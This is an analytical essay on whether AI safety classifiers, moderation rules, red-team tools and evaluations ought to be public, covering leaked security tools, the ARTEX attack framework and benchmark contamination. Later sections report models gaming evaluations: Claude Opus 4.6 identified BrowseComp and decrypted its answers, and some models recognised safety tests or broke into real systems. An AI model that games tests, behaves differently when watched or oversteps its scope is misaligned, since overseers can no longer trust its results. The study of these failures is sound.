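Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, expected "some kind of short-term pain" but robust defences in the long term. For that to happen, outsiders have to find weaknesses, somebody has to retrain the model, and services have to install the new version. Zhang and colleagues partly completed the first step when they found that the model handles exceptions badly. But they studied honest mistakes, so their results provide little evidence about whether the model has become harder to fool. The later steps are less certain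 because a retrained classifier is harder to check than a software patch.

Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, saw little benefit left in secrecy. "Determined jailbreakers are likely to be successful anyway," he told Nolan, so developers might as well have a tool that stops less determined people. He said he and his colleagues had stumbled on a method that got past all the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time. He gave no details of how they measured this, so the figure is hard to assess.

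Trager's argument works best if less determined people can't copy the methods of determined ones. Suppose 1,000 people a month try to misuse the pharmacy's chatbot, of whom 10 are determined and always succeed. If the classifier stops 90% of the other 990, 109 people get through. Now suppose one of the 10 posts a working message online and 330 of the others copy it. Those 330 get through, along with the original 10 and 66 of the remaining 660, for a total of 406. That is nearly four times as many as before, but far fewer than the 1,000 who would get through with no classifier.

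The case for publishing a classifier depends on what a company would otherwise use. Mavroudis pointed out that small firms may be unable to train their own, and for them a public one is probably a clear improvement. A large company that could build a private classifier of similar quality has less to gain.

OpenAI restricts access to some of its classifiers more than others. In November 2026 it offered one that detects images of child sexual abuse, but only to organisations that apply and are approved, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026).

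#### Whose idea of safety

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, raised a problem that would exist even without attackers. He said that if the whole industry adopted OpenAI's standards, "we risk institutionalizing one particular perspective on safety".

gpt-oss-safeguard partly addresses this by letting users write their own policy, whereas Perspective API came with one company's definition of toxicity. But a policy can't define every word in it. If the pharmacy company forbids "pressuring staff", the model's training by OpenAI will influence whether it flags a customer who asks three times.

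OpenAI has also begun to supply policies. In *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), it published a set covering six kinds of risk to teenagers, including dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals. It called them a starting point and urged developers to adapt them. An adviser from Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that helped with the policies, praised them for setting "a meaningful safety floor across the ecosystem". A shared minimum helps developers who have no policies of their own, but it could also make one company's wording the standard, since many people never change a default.

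Developers can choose other models, and the same policy can work with several of them. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which describes a tool to stop AI coding agents from leaking confidential data, tested one unchanged policy file on models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and Anthropic. In October 2026 ROOST and Musubi invited people to a workshop, *Does a Model Follow Your Rules?* (2026), to run their own rules through several open models and see where the models disagreed. A company that did this could find out how much its results depend on OpenAI's reading of its policy. Thickstun's worry therefore seems more serious for the policies than for the model, at least while developers have real alternatives.

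### When many services run the same weights

Services can end up with the same classifier without planning to. Microsoft offers the smaller model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, to its cloud customers through Foundry, and Amazon hosts it too.

Suppose 100 services run identical weights. If an attacker finds a weakness in the model at one service, it can affect all 100. Now suppose that each service retrains the model on its own examples, and that a weakness in one version carries over to a fifth of the others. It then affects the service where the attacker found it and about 20 of the other 99, or about 21 in total. In general, if there are *n* services and a weakness carries over to a share *c* of the others, the number affected is

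1 + *c*(*n* − 1)

The one-fifth figure is invented, and the true figure will depend on the weakness and on how much the retraining changes the model. Services that all start from gpt-oss-safeguard and add a few hundred examples each will probably still share most of their weaknesses. If four-fifths carried over, a weakness would affect about 80 services.

The total of 100 for identical weights is also a maximum, because the services may have different policies. A message that gets past the classifier under a pharmacy's policy might not get past it under a bank's.

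A legal fork without retraining adds no variety. If 50 of the services copied the classifier, renamed it and put a nonprofit in charge, they would be free of OpenAI and so protected if it became a bad owner. All 100 services would still share the same weakness, because only a change to the weights could fix it.

Services that can't afford to retrain could choose different models instead. PolicyLM is one option, and *AdaGuard* (2026) describes policy-reading models in three sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, for judging what AI agents do. If 50 services ran one model and 50 ran another, and one in five weaknesses carried over from one to the other, a weakness would affect 60 services on average, because it would always affect the 50 running the model where it was found and would sometimes affect the other 50.

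Variety also has drawbacks. When everyone runs the same weights, one team can retrain the model and send the new version to all 100 services. With 100 different versions, each affected service has to make its own repair, and some will lack the staff. Variety mainly limits how far a weakness spreads after someone has found it elsewhere. It does little for a service that an attacker has singled out, because the attacker can study that service's version.

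### Osprey's public engine and private rules

A monitor like Osprey has two parts that are easy to separate. The rules describe suspicious behaviour and what to do about it, and the engine checks each event against them. ROOST's *Osprey Example Rules* illustrates this with an imaginary social network that forbids users to say "hello". When someone publishes a post, the network sends Osprey a short record with the user's ID and the text. If the rule finds "hello" in the text, Osprey adds an instruction to ban the user.

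Real rules usually combine several signs. In *How Bluesky Transformed their Safety Operations with Osprey*, Chang describes a rule that Bluesky uses against accounts selling T-shirts. It labels an account as a spammer if the account is new, comes from a country on a high-risk list, and links to a known spam site. The rule is about 20 lines long, and people who have never programmed can understand it.

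Discord released the engine but not its full set of rules. In December 2025 Discord was running 2,288 rules on about 400 million events a day, and a typical event set off about 500 of them. Miller and Ayu say in *Osprey* that Discord couldn't provide all its rules and the functions they call, and give the example of a counting service tied closely to its internal databases. Their reason is practical, and they don't claim that the rules would stop working if spammers read them. Separating the engine from Discord's own systems still took five engineers several months.

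A spammer can learn from the engine's code what kinds of rule a platform could write, but not which rules it has written or how many messages an hour will set off an alert. An attacker who found a bug in the engine could use it against every platform that runs Osprey until programmers fixed it, whereas a gap in one of Bluesky's rules affects only Bluesky. The platforms can therefore share the engine without sharing all their weaknesses. This is harder to arrange with a classifier, because a single set of weights makes all its decisions.

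The split also makes Osprey difficult to capture. As ROOST's *Introducing Osprey V1.0* explains, each platform runs Osprey on its own servers under the Apache 2.0 licence and keeps its logs there. If Osprey's steward tried to favour one platform in a new release, the others could keep the old version and all their rules. ROOST already lists a fork for Bluesky and related networks, and a similar experimental engine that somebody wrote from scratch.

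But outsiders can't check whether private rules are fair, and a newcomer who copies the engine gets little more than the rule about "hello". A large platform can write its own rules. Bluesky's staff added 22 a month with Osprey, up from 13 with their previous tools, because analysts no longer had to ask an engineer to make each change. A small forum may have no analysts or engineers to write rules.

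In *Osprey ATProto Ruleset*, hailey.at shares the rules behind a personal labelling service for Bluesky and a fork of Osprey with the extra parts the rules need. The instructions include a sample rule that reports a new user's first post if it mentions somebody and contains a link. Anyone can copy the whole monitor, including its rules, and build on it, but spammers can read the same files.

### Public detection rules in computer security

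People who moderate online platforms have traditionally kept quiet about their methods. In *Stop Reinventing in Isolation*, a talk about ROOST's work, Blaede and Bertucio sum up the usual fear as "bad actors will figure out how to get around our protections". Bertucio, ROOST's chief operating officer, previously ran Google's open-source office. She says in RedMonk's *Anne Bertucio de Hollembeak on Why Open Source Needs Trust & Safety* (2026) that she was surprised the field lacked the shared open-source components that networking, databases and computer security all depend on.

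Computer security also has public rules, such as Sigma, an open collection of thousands of rules for spotting intruders in a company's logs. Volunteers and security firms write the rules, and companies convert them for the monitoring software they use. A company with two security staff can therefore look for attack techniques it would never have had time to study.

The fear that attackers will get around such rules is justified. In *You Cannot Escape Me*, Uetz, Herzog and colleagues (2024) found that attackers could easily evade almost half the detection rules in a widely used set. They built an open-source tool that flags events similar enough to a rule's target to be likely evasions. They tested it on four weeks of records from a large company's network and more than 500 evasions they had written. It caught most of the evasions with no false alarms.

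Their study supports both sides. Anyone who can read a rule can look for a way around it, but researchers who could read the rules also found the gaps and built something to cover them. The study doesn't compare public rules with private ones, so it can't show how much publication helped attackers. Private rules might have had just as many gaps, with fewer people looking for them.

Public rules are probably more useful against intruders than against spammers. Companies that run the same operating system face many of the same break-in techniques, so a rule that one company writes can help thousands of others. An intruder may also need to take certain steps to steal passwords, no matter what the rules are. The T-shirt seller, by contrast, can get a new web address in minutes. The general idea behind Bluesky's rule would still be worth copying, but its list of spam sites would soon be out of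 date whether or not anyone published it.

In *Building Safety Infrastructure in the Open*, Rao, ROOST's chief technology officer, expects this to happen faster as attackers use AI to learn how defences work and to vary their attacks, and concludes that "static systems will not keep up". If so, a platform's safety will depend less on how long it can keep a rule secret and more on how quickly its staff can replace it.

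## What leaked red-team tools show

Companies and governments have sometimes lost control of security software they meant to restrict, and the results give some idea of the effects of publishing it. Most of the best-known cases involve red-team tools, which imitate an attacker to find weaknesses. The events people call leaks have had very different consequences.

Suppose a mistake on the pharmacy company's website lets outsiders read customers' prescriptions. If someone publishes a description of the mistake before the company knows about it, the company has to hurry to fix it, but attackers still have to work out how to use it. If someone publishes a working program that exploits the mistake, people who could never have written the program can run it against any site that hasn't installed the fix. Publishing the weights of the company's classifier reveals a defence, which helps people get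 past the classifier, but the weights can't themselves break into anything.

The history of leaked attack tools is only loosely relevant to open classifiers. An open red-team tool for AI, such as Promptfoo, is more like a published attack tool.

### The NSA's tools and WannaCry

A hacker or group called the Shadow Brokers obtained tools that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had built to break into computers. They announced an auction of dozens of these tools on 7 January 2017, according to Packet Storm's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*. One of the NSA's tools, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows. The NSA warned Microsoft after learning of the theft, and Microsoft released a patch on 14 March. The Shadow Brokers published the tools on 14 April. On 12 May, attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files, demanded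 a ransom and copied itself to other computers. Fortune (2017) reported infections in at least 150 countries.

The flaw was no longer secret when WannaCry broke out, since Microsoft had patched it 59 days earlier. In *WannaCry and Vulnerabilities*, Schneier notes that WannaCry could infect only unpatched computers, some running versions of Windows that Microsoft normally no longer supported. He thinks the NSA's warning prevented "a true disaster", because without it Microsoft might not have had a patch ready when the tools leaked.

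A patch protects only the people who install it. The day after the Shadow Brokers released the tools, *Microsoft’s Quiet Patching of Shadow Brokers’ NSA Hacks Signals Policy Win* (Hackett, 2017) called the release an apocalypse "that wasn't". Four weeks later, WannaCry spread through the many computers that still lacked the patch. Another tool in the collection used a flaw that Microsoft had patched in October 2008, according to Wccftech's *The NSA Effect*. The NSA may have kept that tool because some computers still lacked the fix more than eight years later.

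The dates also allow a rough comparison between publishing a flaw and publishing a tool. Russo, a fellow at Indiana University, argues that the March patch effectively disclosed the flaw, and skilled programmers can often find a flaw by comparing software before and after a patch. No worldwide outbreak followed in the month after the patch, but one came within four weeks of the tool's release. This fits the idea that a finished tool does more harm than knowledge of a flaw. But it is only one case, and attackers might have built their own tool given another month.

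North Korea and Russia used the NSA's stolen tools in destructive attacks that cost more than $10 billion in all, according to an account quoted in Schneier (2020), *FireEye Hacked*. WannaCry caused only part of that damage. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, criticised governments for "stockpiling" software flaws they often couldn't keep secret.

IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?* points out that the NSA told Microsoft about the theft but not the public. Packet Storm's account includes a complaint that no senior official had told the world how serious the flaw was. Companies that were putting off the patch might have installed it sooner if they had known that someone had stolen a working attack.

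### FireEye's stolen tools

FireEye, a security company, handled a similar theft much more openly. On 8 December 2020, FireEye (2020) announced that a state-sponsored attacker had stolen the tools its staff used to test customers' defences. It didn't know whether the attacker meant to use the tools or publish them. With the announcement, it released hundreds of countermeasures for other organisations to use, which it had already built into its own products.

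The tools stolen from FireEye did not exploit any flaws unknown to the software's makers, according to *Theft of FireEye Red Team Tools* (2020) by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. When it was published, CISA had received no reports of anyone using the tools maliciously. FireEye had largely built the tools from malware it had seen in earlier attacks, so a capable thief probably gained convenience more than new abilities.

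Nothing like WannaCry followed, but it is hard to say how much FireEye's countermeasures contributed. The company soon traced the break-in to a tampered update of SolarWinds' network management software, which the same intruders had used to enter US government agencies. Intruders that capable may have had little need for FireEye's tools and no reason to publish them.

FireEye published its countermeasures, so the thieves could study them and alter the stolen tools to avoid detection. FireEye evidently thought this risk was worth taking. The thieves already had the tools, so keeping the countermeasures secret would have left most other organisations unprotected. The owner of a secret classifier is in a different position, because attackers don't yet have a copy to practise on.

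### Pirated copies of Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike is a commercial program that security teams use to simulate attacks on their own networks. Its owner, Fortra, sells it only to customers it has checked, but criminals use pirated copies to keep control of computers they have broken into. In *Operation Morpheus took down 593 Cobalt Strike servers used by threat actors*, Paganini (2024) calls pirated versions quite easy to find. He lists APT29, a group linked to Russian intelligence, and the Conti ransomware gang among the users.

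Cobalt Strike doesn't depend on any single flaw, so no patch could make the pirated copies useless. Instead, in 2023, Fortra, Microsoft and Health-ISAC, through which healthcare organisations share security information, obtained a US court order that allowed them to disrupt the servers criminals used to run these copies.

Police in several countries followed in June 2024 with Operation Morpheus, the result of an investigation begun in 2021. According to Fortra's *Europol Coordinates Global Action Against Criminal Abuse of Cobalt Strike*, the police flagged 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries, and 593 were offline by the end of the week. The criminals still had the program, though, and could rent other servers. Fortra said in 2025 that it was observing 80% fewer unauthorised copies than two years earlier. If so, repeated action works reasonably well, although some gangs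 may have moved to other tools.

The sales restrictions also kept out some defenders. Vumetric's *Europol nukes nearly 600 IP addresses in Cobalt Strike crackdown* (2024) includes a complaint that Cobalt Strike's previous owner had restricted security companies from buying licences. A company trying to detect the program might therefore have had no lawful copy to study, even though criminals could study pirated ones.

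### What restriction achieved

| | NSA tools | FireEye tools | Cobalt Strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| How outsiders got them | Theft, then publication | Theft | Piracy |
| State of patching | Patch for EternalBlue's flaw available two months before WannaCry | No unknown flaws involved | No single flaw to patch |
| Who could respond | Microsoft, then everyone who ran Windows | Anyone who installed the countermeasures | Courts, police and service providers |
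| Known damage | Infections in at least 150 countries, and over $10 billion including other attacks | No malicious use reported by 8 December 2020 | Many ransomware attacks, with no agreed total |

A spy agency, a security company and a software vendor all failed to keep their tools away from attackers. The public seldom hears about tools that stay secret, so these cases don't show that restriction always fails. But anyone who restricts a powerful tool should plan for a leak, including how to tell defenders what to look for. FireEye told them on the day it announced the theft, whereas many Windows users learned of the danger from WannaCry.

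Defenders can study an open tool from the day it comes out, so they never face a leaked tool that only attackers have seen. However, a restricted tool that doesn't leak gives attackers nothing. The argument that restricted tools leak anyway is stronger for tools that many people hold, such as Cobalt Strike, and weaker for a tool that a few people keep on a well-protected machine.

### Attack tools published on purpose

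In July 2026 (August, according to Greig's report on the FBI alert), a developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX, an open-source program that uses AI agents to test whether someone could break into a network. Attackers were using it by August, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). ARTEX has no AI model of its own and directs whichever one the user connects. Vehent (2026), in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models*, writes that the recent attacks needed neither the most advanced models nor previously unknown flaws.

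The FBI reports that people with little technical skill can use ARTEX to run complicated attacks on several targets at once. In some cases, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. The FBI's alert of 13 November describes another attack, in which attackers accessed more than 2,250 customer accounts at the backup service ConnectWise Cloud Backup, but the version reprinted six days later in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) describes only attempted sign-ins.

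Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that the developer said ARTEX was for authorised testing and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it. The developer took the code down on 8 October, but ARTEX survived in archived copies, a commercial version and what the FBI calls "community forks". The right that would let the pharmacy company keep using a harness after Larch turned against its users also lets criminals keep using an attack tool after its author withdraws it.

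It is hard to tell how widely people use these copies. The FBI cites researchers who had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet by early November. ThreatRoundup (2026) repeats The Hacker News's (2026) count of 8,427 panels between June and late November, 90% of which first appeared after the developer removed the code. Some of the panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers. Publicity about ARTEX may also have attracted users, so the growth doesn't show that removing the code made things worse.

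#### How much the tools help attackers

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) on 24 November, having seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that organisations in several sectors described attacks with frameworks originally made for red teams. The NCSC's main finding was that attackers were exploiting weaknesses faster, but the weaknesses were all familiar and the frameworks gave the attackers no new capability. It thought that ordinary good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

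American officials reached similar conclusions. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. It finds that attackers used the same techniques as before, but faster and on a larger scale. Greig's *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (2026) reports that CISA declined to say how many federal agencies were affected. On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) described ARTEX as an example of a broader shift towards largely automated attacks.

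A tool with no new techniques can still do a lot of harm if it lets more people attack more targets. Suppose 20 skilled criminals each attack five companies a month and succeed 40% of the time, causing 40 break-ins. A free tool then lets 200 beginners each attack 20 companies a month. Even if only 2% of their attacks succeed, they add 80 break-ins and triple the total. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) warns that such frameworks, when misused, lower the level of skill attackers need.

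Anthropic found something similar when it studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that "orchestration", meaning how well users organised the AI's work, now separated dangerous users from less dangerous ones better than technical skill did. ARTEX supplies much of that organisation ready-made. But Anthropic could study only people it had caught misusing its own models, and they may differ from attackers who use other models.

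The NCSC blames cheap, capable open models and illegal resellers of access to closed models, as well as the frameworks. Each makes the others more useful, so counting ARTEX attacks can't establish how many would have happened without ARTEX. Attackers could have used one of the five other frameworks the NCSC names.

The frameworks are fast, but they also make a lot of noise on a network, which Zorz (2026), in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, describes as trading stealth for speed. The noise makes them easy to detect, though the NCSC warns that future frameworks may be quieter. Detection helps only if somebody can act in time, and the fastest attacks may be over before a small security team has met to discuss them.

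#### What defenders gain

Easier tools help defenders too. In June 2026 the NCSC's director of operations said the latest AI models were "democratizing" red teaming within the UK government (Witts, 2026, *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead"*). A company with no security experts might use an open framework to find and fix a hole in its website before anyone else noticed it.

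The two groups overlap. *Commercial offensive cyber capabilities* (2025), research for the UK government's DSIT, puts legal testers and their toolmakers in the same commercial sector as groups that break into systems for paying customers, usually without the target's consent.

The official reports don't show whether attackers or defenders gain more, because agencies record break-ins but have no comparable count of the holes companies closed after testing themselves. David Chismon, who co-wrote the NCSC's post, has warned that AI will probably help attackers more in the short term because automated defences are not yet mature. His judgment is informed, but it concerns AI in general and doesn't isolate the effect of publishing red-team tools.

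### From network attacks to AI testing tools

The frameworks that CISA and the NCSC name are for attacking networks, and neither agency lists a tool for testing AI models, such as Promptfoo or Petri. People could still be misusing those tools. A criminal who used Promptfoo to get painkillers from the pharmacy's chatbot might appear in the company's logs, but probably not in a report about intrusions into government networks.

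A leaked tool may make less difference to the skill an attacker needs when the target is a chatbot. Breaking into a network takes a series of technical steps that ARTEX can automate, but anyone who can type can already try to persuade a chatbot to do something it shouldn't. Promptfoo would mainly save such a person time and supply ideas they might not have had. If they pointed it at the pharmacy's public website, it would send many suspicious messages in a short time, a pattern that monitors are good at detecting.

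The damage from a successful attack also depends on what the AI system can do. A chatbot that only answers questions may reveal information it should have withheld. One that can renew prescriptions or issue refunds is more like a computer on the company's network, so the experience with ARTEX is more relevant to it.

AI tools may be worse in one respect, because the weaknesses they find may take longer to fix. Most of the weaknesses that ARTEX attackers used had known remedies, so a company could protect itself by applying the ones it had put off. If Promptfoo finds a wording that gets past the pharmacy's classifier, the company may have to retrain the classifier, while an attacker who finds the same wording with Promptfoo can use it immediately.

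## Evaluations that the tested model can read

Publishing a test has a drawback even when nobody misuses it. Developers train AI models on huge amounts of web text and often let them search the web, so a model may have seen a public test during training or find the answers while taking it.

### Memory, practice and recognition

Suppose a published test consists of 200 attempts to talk a pharmacy's chatbot into supplying drugs without a prescription, and a new model refuses 190 of them. Its 95% score may overstate how safe it is.

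The model may have memorised the test. If its training data contained the 200 prompts along with proper refusals, it may refuse those exact requests but comply when they are reworded. Or its developer may have known about the test and trained it on thousands of similar prompts. The model would then really be better at refusing requests for drugs, but its score would be little evidence of how it handles, say, a request for another customer's records. Or the model may recognise from the prompts' artificial style that it is being tested, and behave more carefully than it would with a customer.

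A tester can expose memorisation by rewording the prompts, and can expose narrow practice by trying another kind of misuse. The prompts have to look like real customers' messages to keep the model from recognising the test.

Memorisation can noticeably raise test scores. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which researchers wrote new questions to match a well-known public test of school mathematics. Accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new questions. Developers can't always rule out memorisation in their own results. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports a score of 99.79% on AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition, but warns that contamination may have inflated it.

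Leaked answers help a weak model more than a strong one. Let *p* be the share of questions a model can answer unaided and *c* the share whose answers have leaked to it. If the leaked questions are no harder than the rest and the model always uses a leaked answer, its expected score is

*p* + *c*(1 − *p*)

A model that can answer 25% of the questions gains 7.5 points if 10% of the answers leak, while one that can answer 97% gains less than 2 points even if 60% of the answers leak.

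### Finding the answers during the test

A model with web access can look up a test that was never in its training data. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) gave Perplexity's search agents the 2,500 expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found a copy of the test, answers included, on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. One agent worked out a different answer, then replaced it with the leaked one. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. This lowers the score on the whole test by well under a point, though Han and colleagues note that a single point can change which model leads the ranking.

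Third parties had uploaded some of these copies. A dataset's owner can require registration before download, but anyone who has registered can upload a copy that doesn't require it. Easy copying protects users when a harness is captured, but it also spreads the answers to a test.

Old exam questions are especially easy for a model to find online. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on six sets of medical questions, many of which also appear on exam-preparation sites and forums. On the worst-affected set, one agent found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. On another set, Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions. It scored 97% without web search, so the leak could raise its score by at most three points. With search it scored 99%, which is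 close to what the formula predicts.

Testers can also check directly whether an agent is copying. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) compares an agent's behavior when it receives the correct value during a task with its behavior when it receives a matching incorrect one. An agent that adopts whichever value it gets is probably not working out the answer.

### What happened on BrowseComp

BrowseComp is an OpenAI test with 1,266 questions whose answers are on the web but hard to find. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on it in two set-ups, one with a single agent and one with a lead agent that divided the work among several others. On 6 March 2026, a month after publishing the scores, Anthropic corrected them because a better check had flagged more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways.

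| | Single agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|
| Newly flagged answers | 3 (0.24%) | 11 (0.87%) |
| Anthropic's correction | Marked all 3 wrong | Blocked the leaks and reran the 11 questions, of which the model got 8 right |
| Score before | 83.97% | 86.81% |
| Score after | 83.73% | 86.57% |

In two of the 11 cases, the model came to suspect that the question belonged to a test, identified the test as BrowseComp and recovered the answers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test*. Anthropic said this was the first documented case of a model doing so without knowing beforehand which test it faced. The model tried the same approach on 16 other questions and failed. The other nine cases were presumably ordinary leaks, in which the agents came across an answer while searching.

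The leaks were more common with several agents, probably because together they ran more searches. The leaks made little difference to the score because the model could answer most of the affected questions without them.

Anthropic doesn't consider the behaviour a security problem, because nobody had told the model to limit its search. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public log of AI incidents, classes it as a hazard because AI systems might get around other controls in the same way. BrowseComp stayed in use, and Natural 20's *Mythos 5 just got released* reports that a later Anthropic model scored 93.3% on it with several agents.

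### Which decision caused the leak

The public code contributed to the two cases in which the model recovered the answers. OpenAI had encrypted the answers, but the key was public too. Kerckhoffs's principle requires the key to stay secret even when the method is public. An open licence on a harness doesn't oblige its owner to publish the answers to a test or the key that decrypts them. Closing the code also would not have prevented the nine ordinary leaks, which required only a page with the answer on it.

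Web access made all 11 cases possible, but testers can't simply remove it, because BrowseComp measures how well a model searches. They can block pages that contain answers, as Anthropic did, if they know which pages those are. Filtering by date is unreliable. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues asked for pages from before a cut-off date, so that a model could try to forecast events that had since happened. Google's filter still let through pages that gave away the answer to 41% of the questions, and DuckDuckGo's did so for 55%. Wang and colleagues recommend giving every model the same closed collection of sources instead. This prevents most leaks, but the collection is much smaller and tidier than the web.

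Publishing the answers did the most damage. If OpenAI had released the harness but kept the questions and answers private, the agents would have had almost nothing to find. Anthropic could still have run the same code with the same web access if OpenAI had shared the questions in confidence.

Even private questions can become public during a test. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, a commentary on the BrowseComp case, describes how some commercial websites automatically turn each search query into a lasting public page. An agent that types part of a private question into such a site may publish that part where later agents can find it.

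### Markers, fresh questions and private ones

Test authors have tried several ways to keep their questions out of training data. One is to put a canary, a long random string of characters, in a test's files so that developers can recognise the files and exclude them. *Reasons to care about canary strings* says that researchers introduced the canary in 2022 with a collection of tests called BIG-bench.

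A marker works only if people who copy the test also copy the marker and developers filter for it. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can reproduce the BIG-bench marker, so it was evidently in their training data. This doesn't prove that the tests were there too, because people also quote the marker when they discuss tests. Google filters for the text of known test questions instead of markers. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini considers this the stronger method, because it also catches copies that have lost the marker. *Reasons to care about canary strings* argues for using both, since markers can flag related material that isn't on any list of questions.

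Related material can affect safety tests. In one published experiment, researchers instructed a model to play down animal welfare for the sake of a fictional company, Jones Foods. An early version of Claude Opus 4 learned from the published transcripts and sometimes cited Jones Foods' instructions when nobody had given it any. Anthropic trained most of this behaviour away and began adding marker strings to the transcripts it publishes, according to a passage Willison quotes. An early version of Opus 4.6 still occasionally mentioned the instructions but never followed them.

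Another approach is to keep writing new questions. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) contains 335 questions that depend on facts from the 90 days before its developers built it. Without web search, every model answered fewer than 2% of them, but one model had answered 44.5% of BrowseComp's questions without search when given four attempts at each. With web search, 11 models scored between 14 and 36 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people found the two tests about equally hard. Among the seven open models, DeepSeek v3.2 ranked last on BrowseComp and second on LiveBrowseComp. Contamination doesn't explain all of the drop, because a model may have learned an obscure fact from ordinary text without seeing the question.

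New questions take a lot of work, since several people have to check each one, and they make it hard to compare this year's scores with last year's. A lower score on newer material is also hard to interpret. Zhang, Dev and colleagues found in *Test of Time* that the trend in scores over time can look very different depending on whether a language model wrote the questions or the researchers took fill-in-the-blank questions directly from the same material. LiveBrowseComp's questions are on Hugging Face, so they will presumably leak eventually.

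A test set that its owner never publishes should stay useful for longer than a published one. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps private questions for its ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a model must work out a rule from a few examples. It reported that Opus 4.6 scored 94% on the first version and 69% on the second. Anthropic had trained the model on the public questions for the first version, but had not trained it specifically for the second. Keeping questions private prevented the model from memorising their answers, but Anthropic could still train it on that type of puzzle. The gap between the scores doesn't show how much this training helped, because the second version is also harder.

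Testing a closed model also means sending the private questions to its developer's servers. The owner of the test then has to trust the developer not to keep them.

### Models that recognise safety tests

It is a bigger problem for a model to recognize a safety test than a test of ability. A model that notices it is being tested can refuse a dangerous request that it might otherwise have accepted, but noticing the test isn't enough to let it answer a hard mathematics question.

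The UK AI Security Institute examined this before the release of Opus 4.6, while testing whether the model would sabotage safety research. Anthropic published its results:

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned a test in its own words | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picked the test out of two conversations when asked | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognised a single conversation as a test when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

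Opus 4.6 was the best of the three models at recognising tests but the least likely to mention them, so counting mentions alone would have wrongly ranked it last at recognising them. The institute found no sabotage, but warned that the model might behave differently if it had a real opportunity.

Apollo Research ran into a different form of the same problem. In its preliminary tests, early versions of Opus 4.6 often did say that they thought they were being tested. Apollo saw no serious misbehaviour, but it decided that it couldn't learn much without far more work and gave no formal assessment.

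Researchers can look for signs that a model recognizes a test in its internal activity as well as in what it writes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models. Given one prompt from a test and one from ordinary use, the best classifier for each model ranked the test prompt as more likely to be a test over 70% of the time. The models' internal activity therefore contains information that helps distinguish tests from ordinary use, though this doesn't show that the models use it.

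Anthropic used a similar approach on Claude Mythos Preview, its restricted model. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on that model's system card, reports signs that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of conversations from the main test of its behaviour. Clear internal signs of this suspicion appeared in 6.8% of individual replies, but the model also mentioned it in only 0.3% of replies.

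The problem persists in newer models. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models. According to *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of the system card's summary, the rates were also significant for Mythos 5, which didn't always voice its suspicion. Such results are hard to compare because researchers measure different things. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims can mislead unless they specify the kind of recognition measured.

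Models can also make the opposite mistake and take a real environment for a simulated one. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes models that broke into real companies' systems during tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, and the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

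Keeping the questions private does only a little to stop a model from recognizing a test. Published transcripts may teach models what tests look like, but Opus 4.6 became suspicious of BrowseComp because the question was oddly specific, and a private question can be just as odd. The pharmacy company would do better to build its test from real customers' messages, with the names removed.

### Who checks a private test

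Keeping the questions private gives whoever holds them back the power to skew the results. Suppose Larch drafts 1,000 prompts for its harness and finds that its own model and a competitor's each refuse 900 of them, with no failures in common. Larch then discards 50 of the prompts its own model failed. On the remaining 950, Larch's model still refuses 900 (95%), but the competitor's refuses only 850 (89%).

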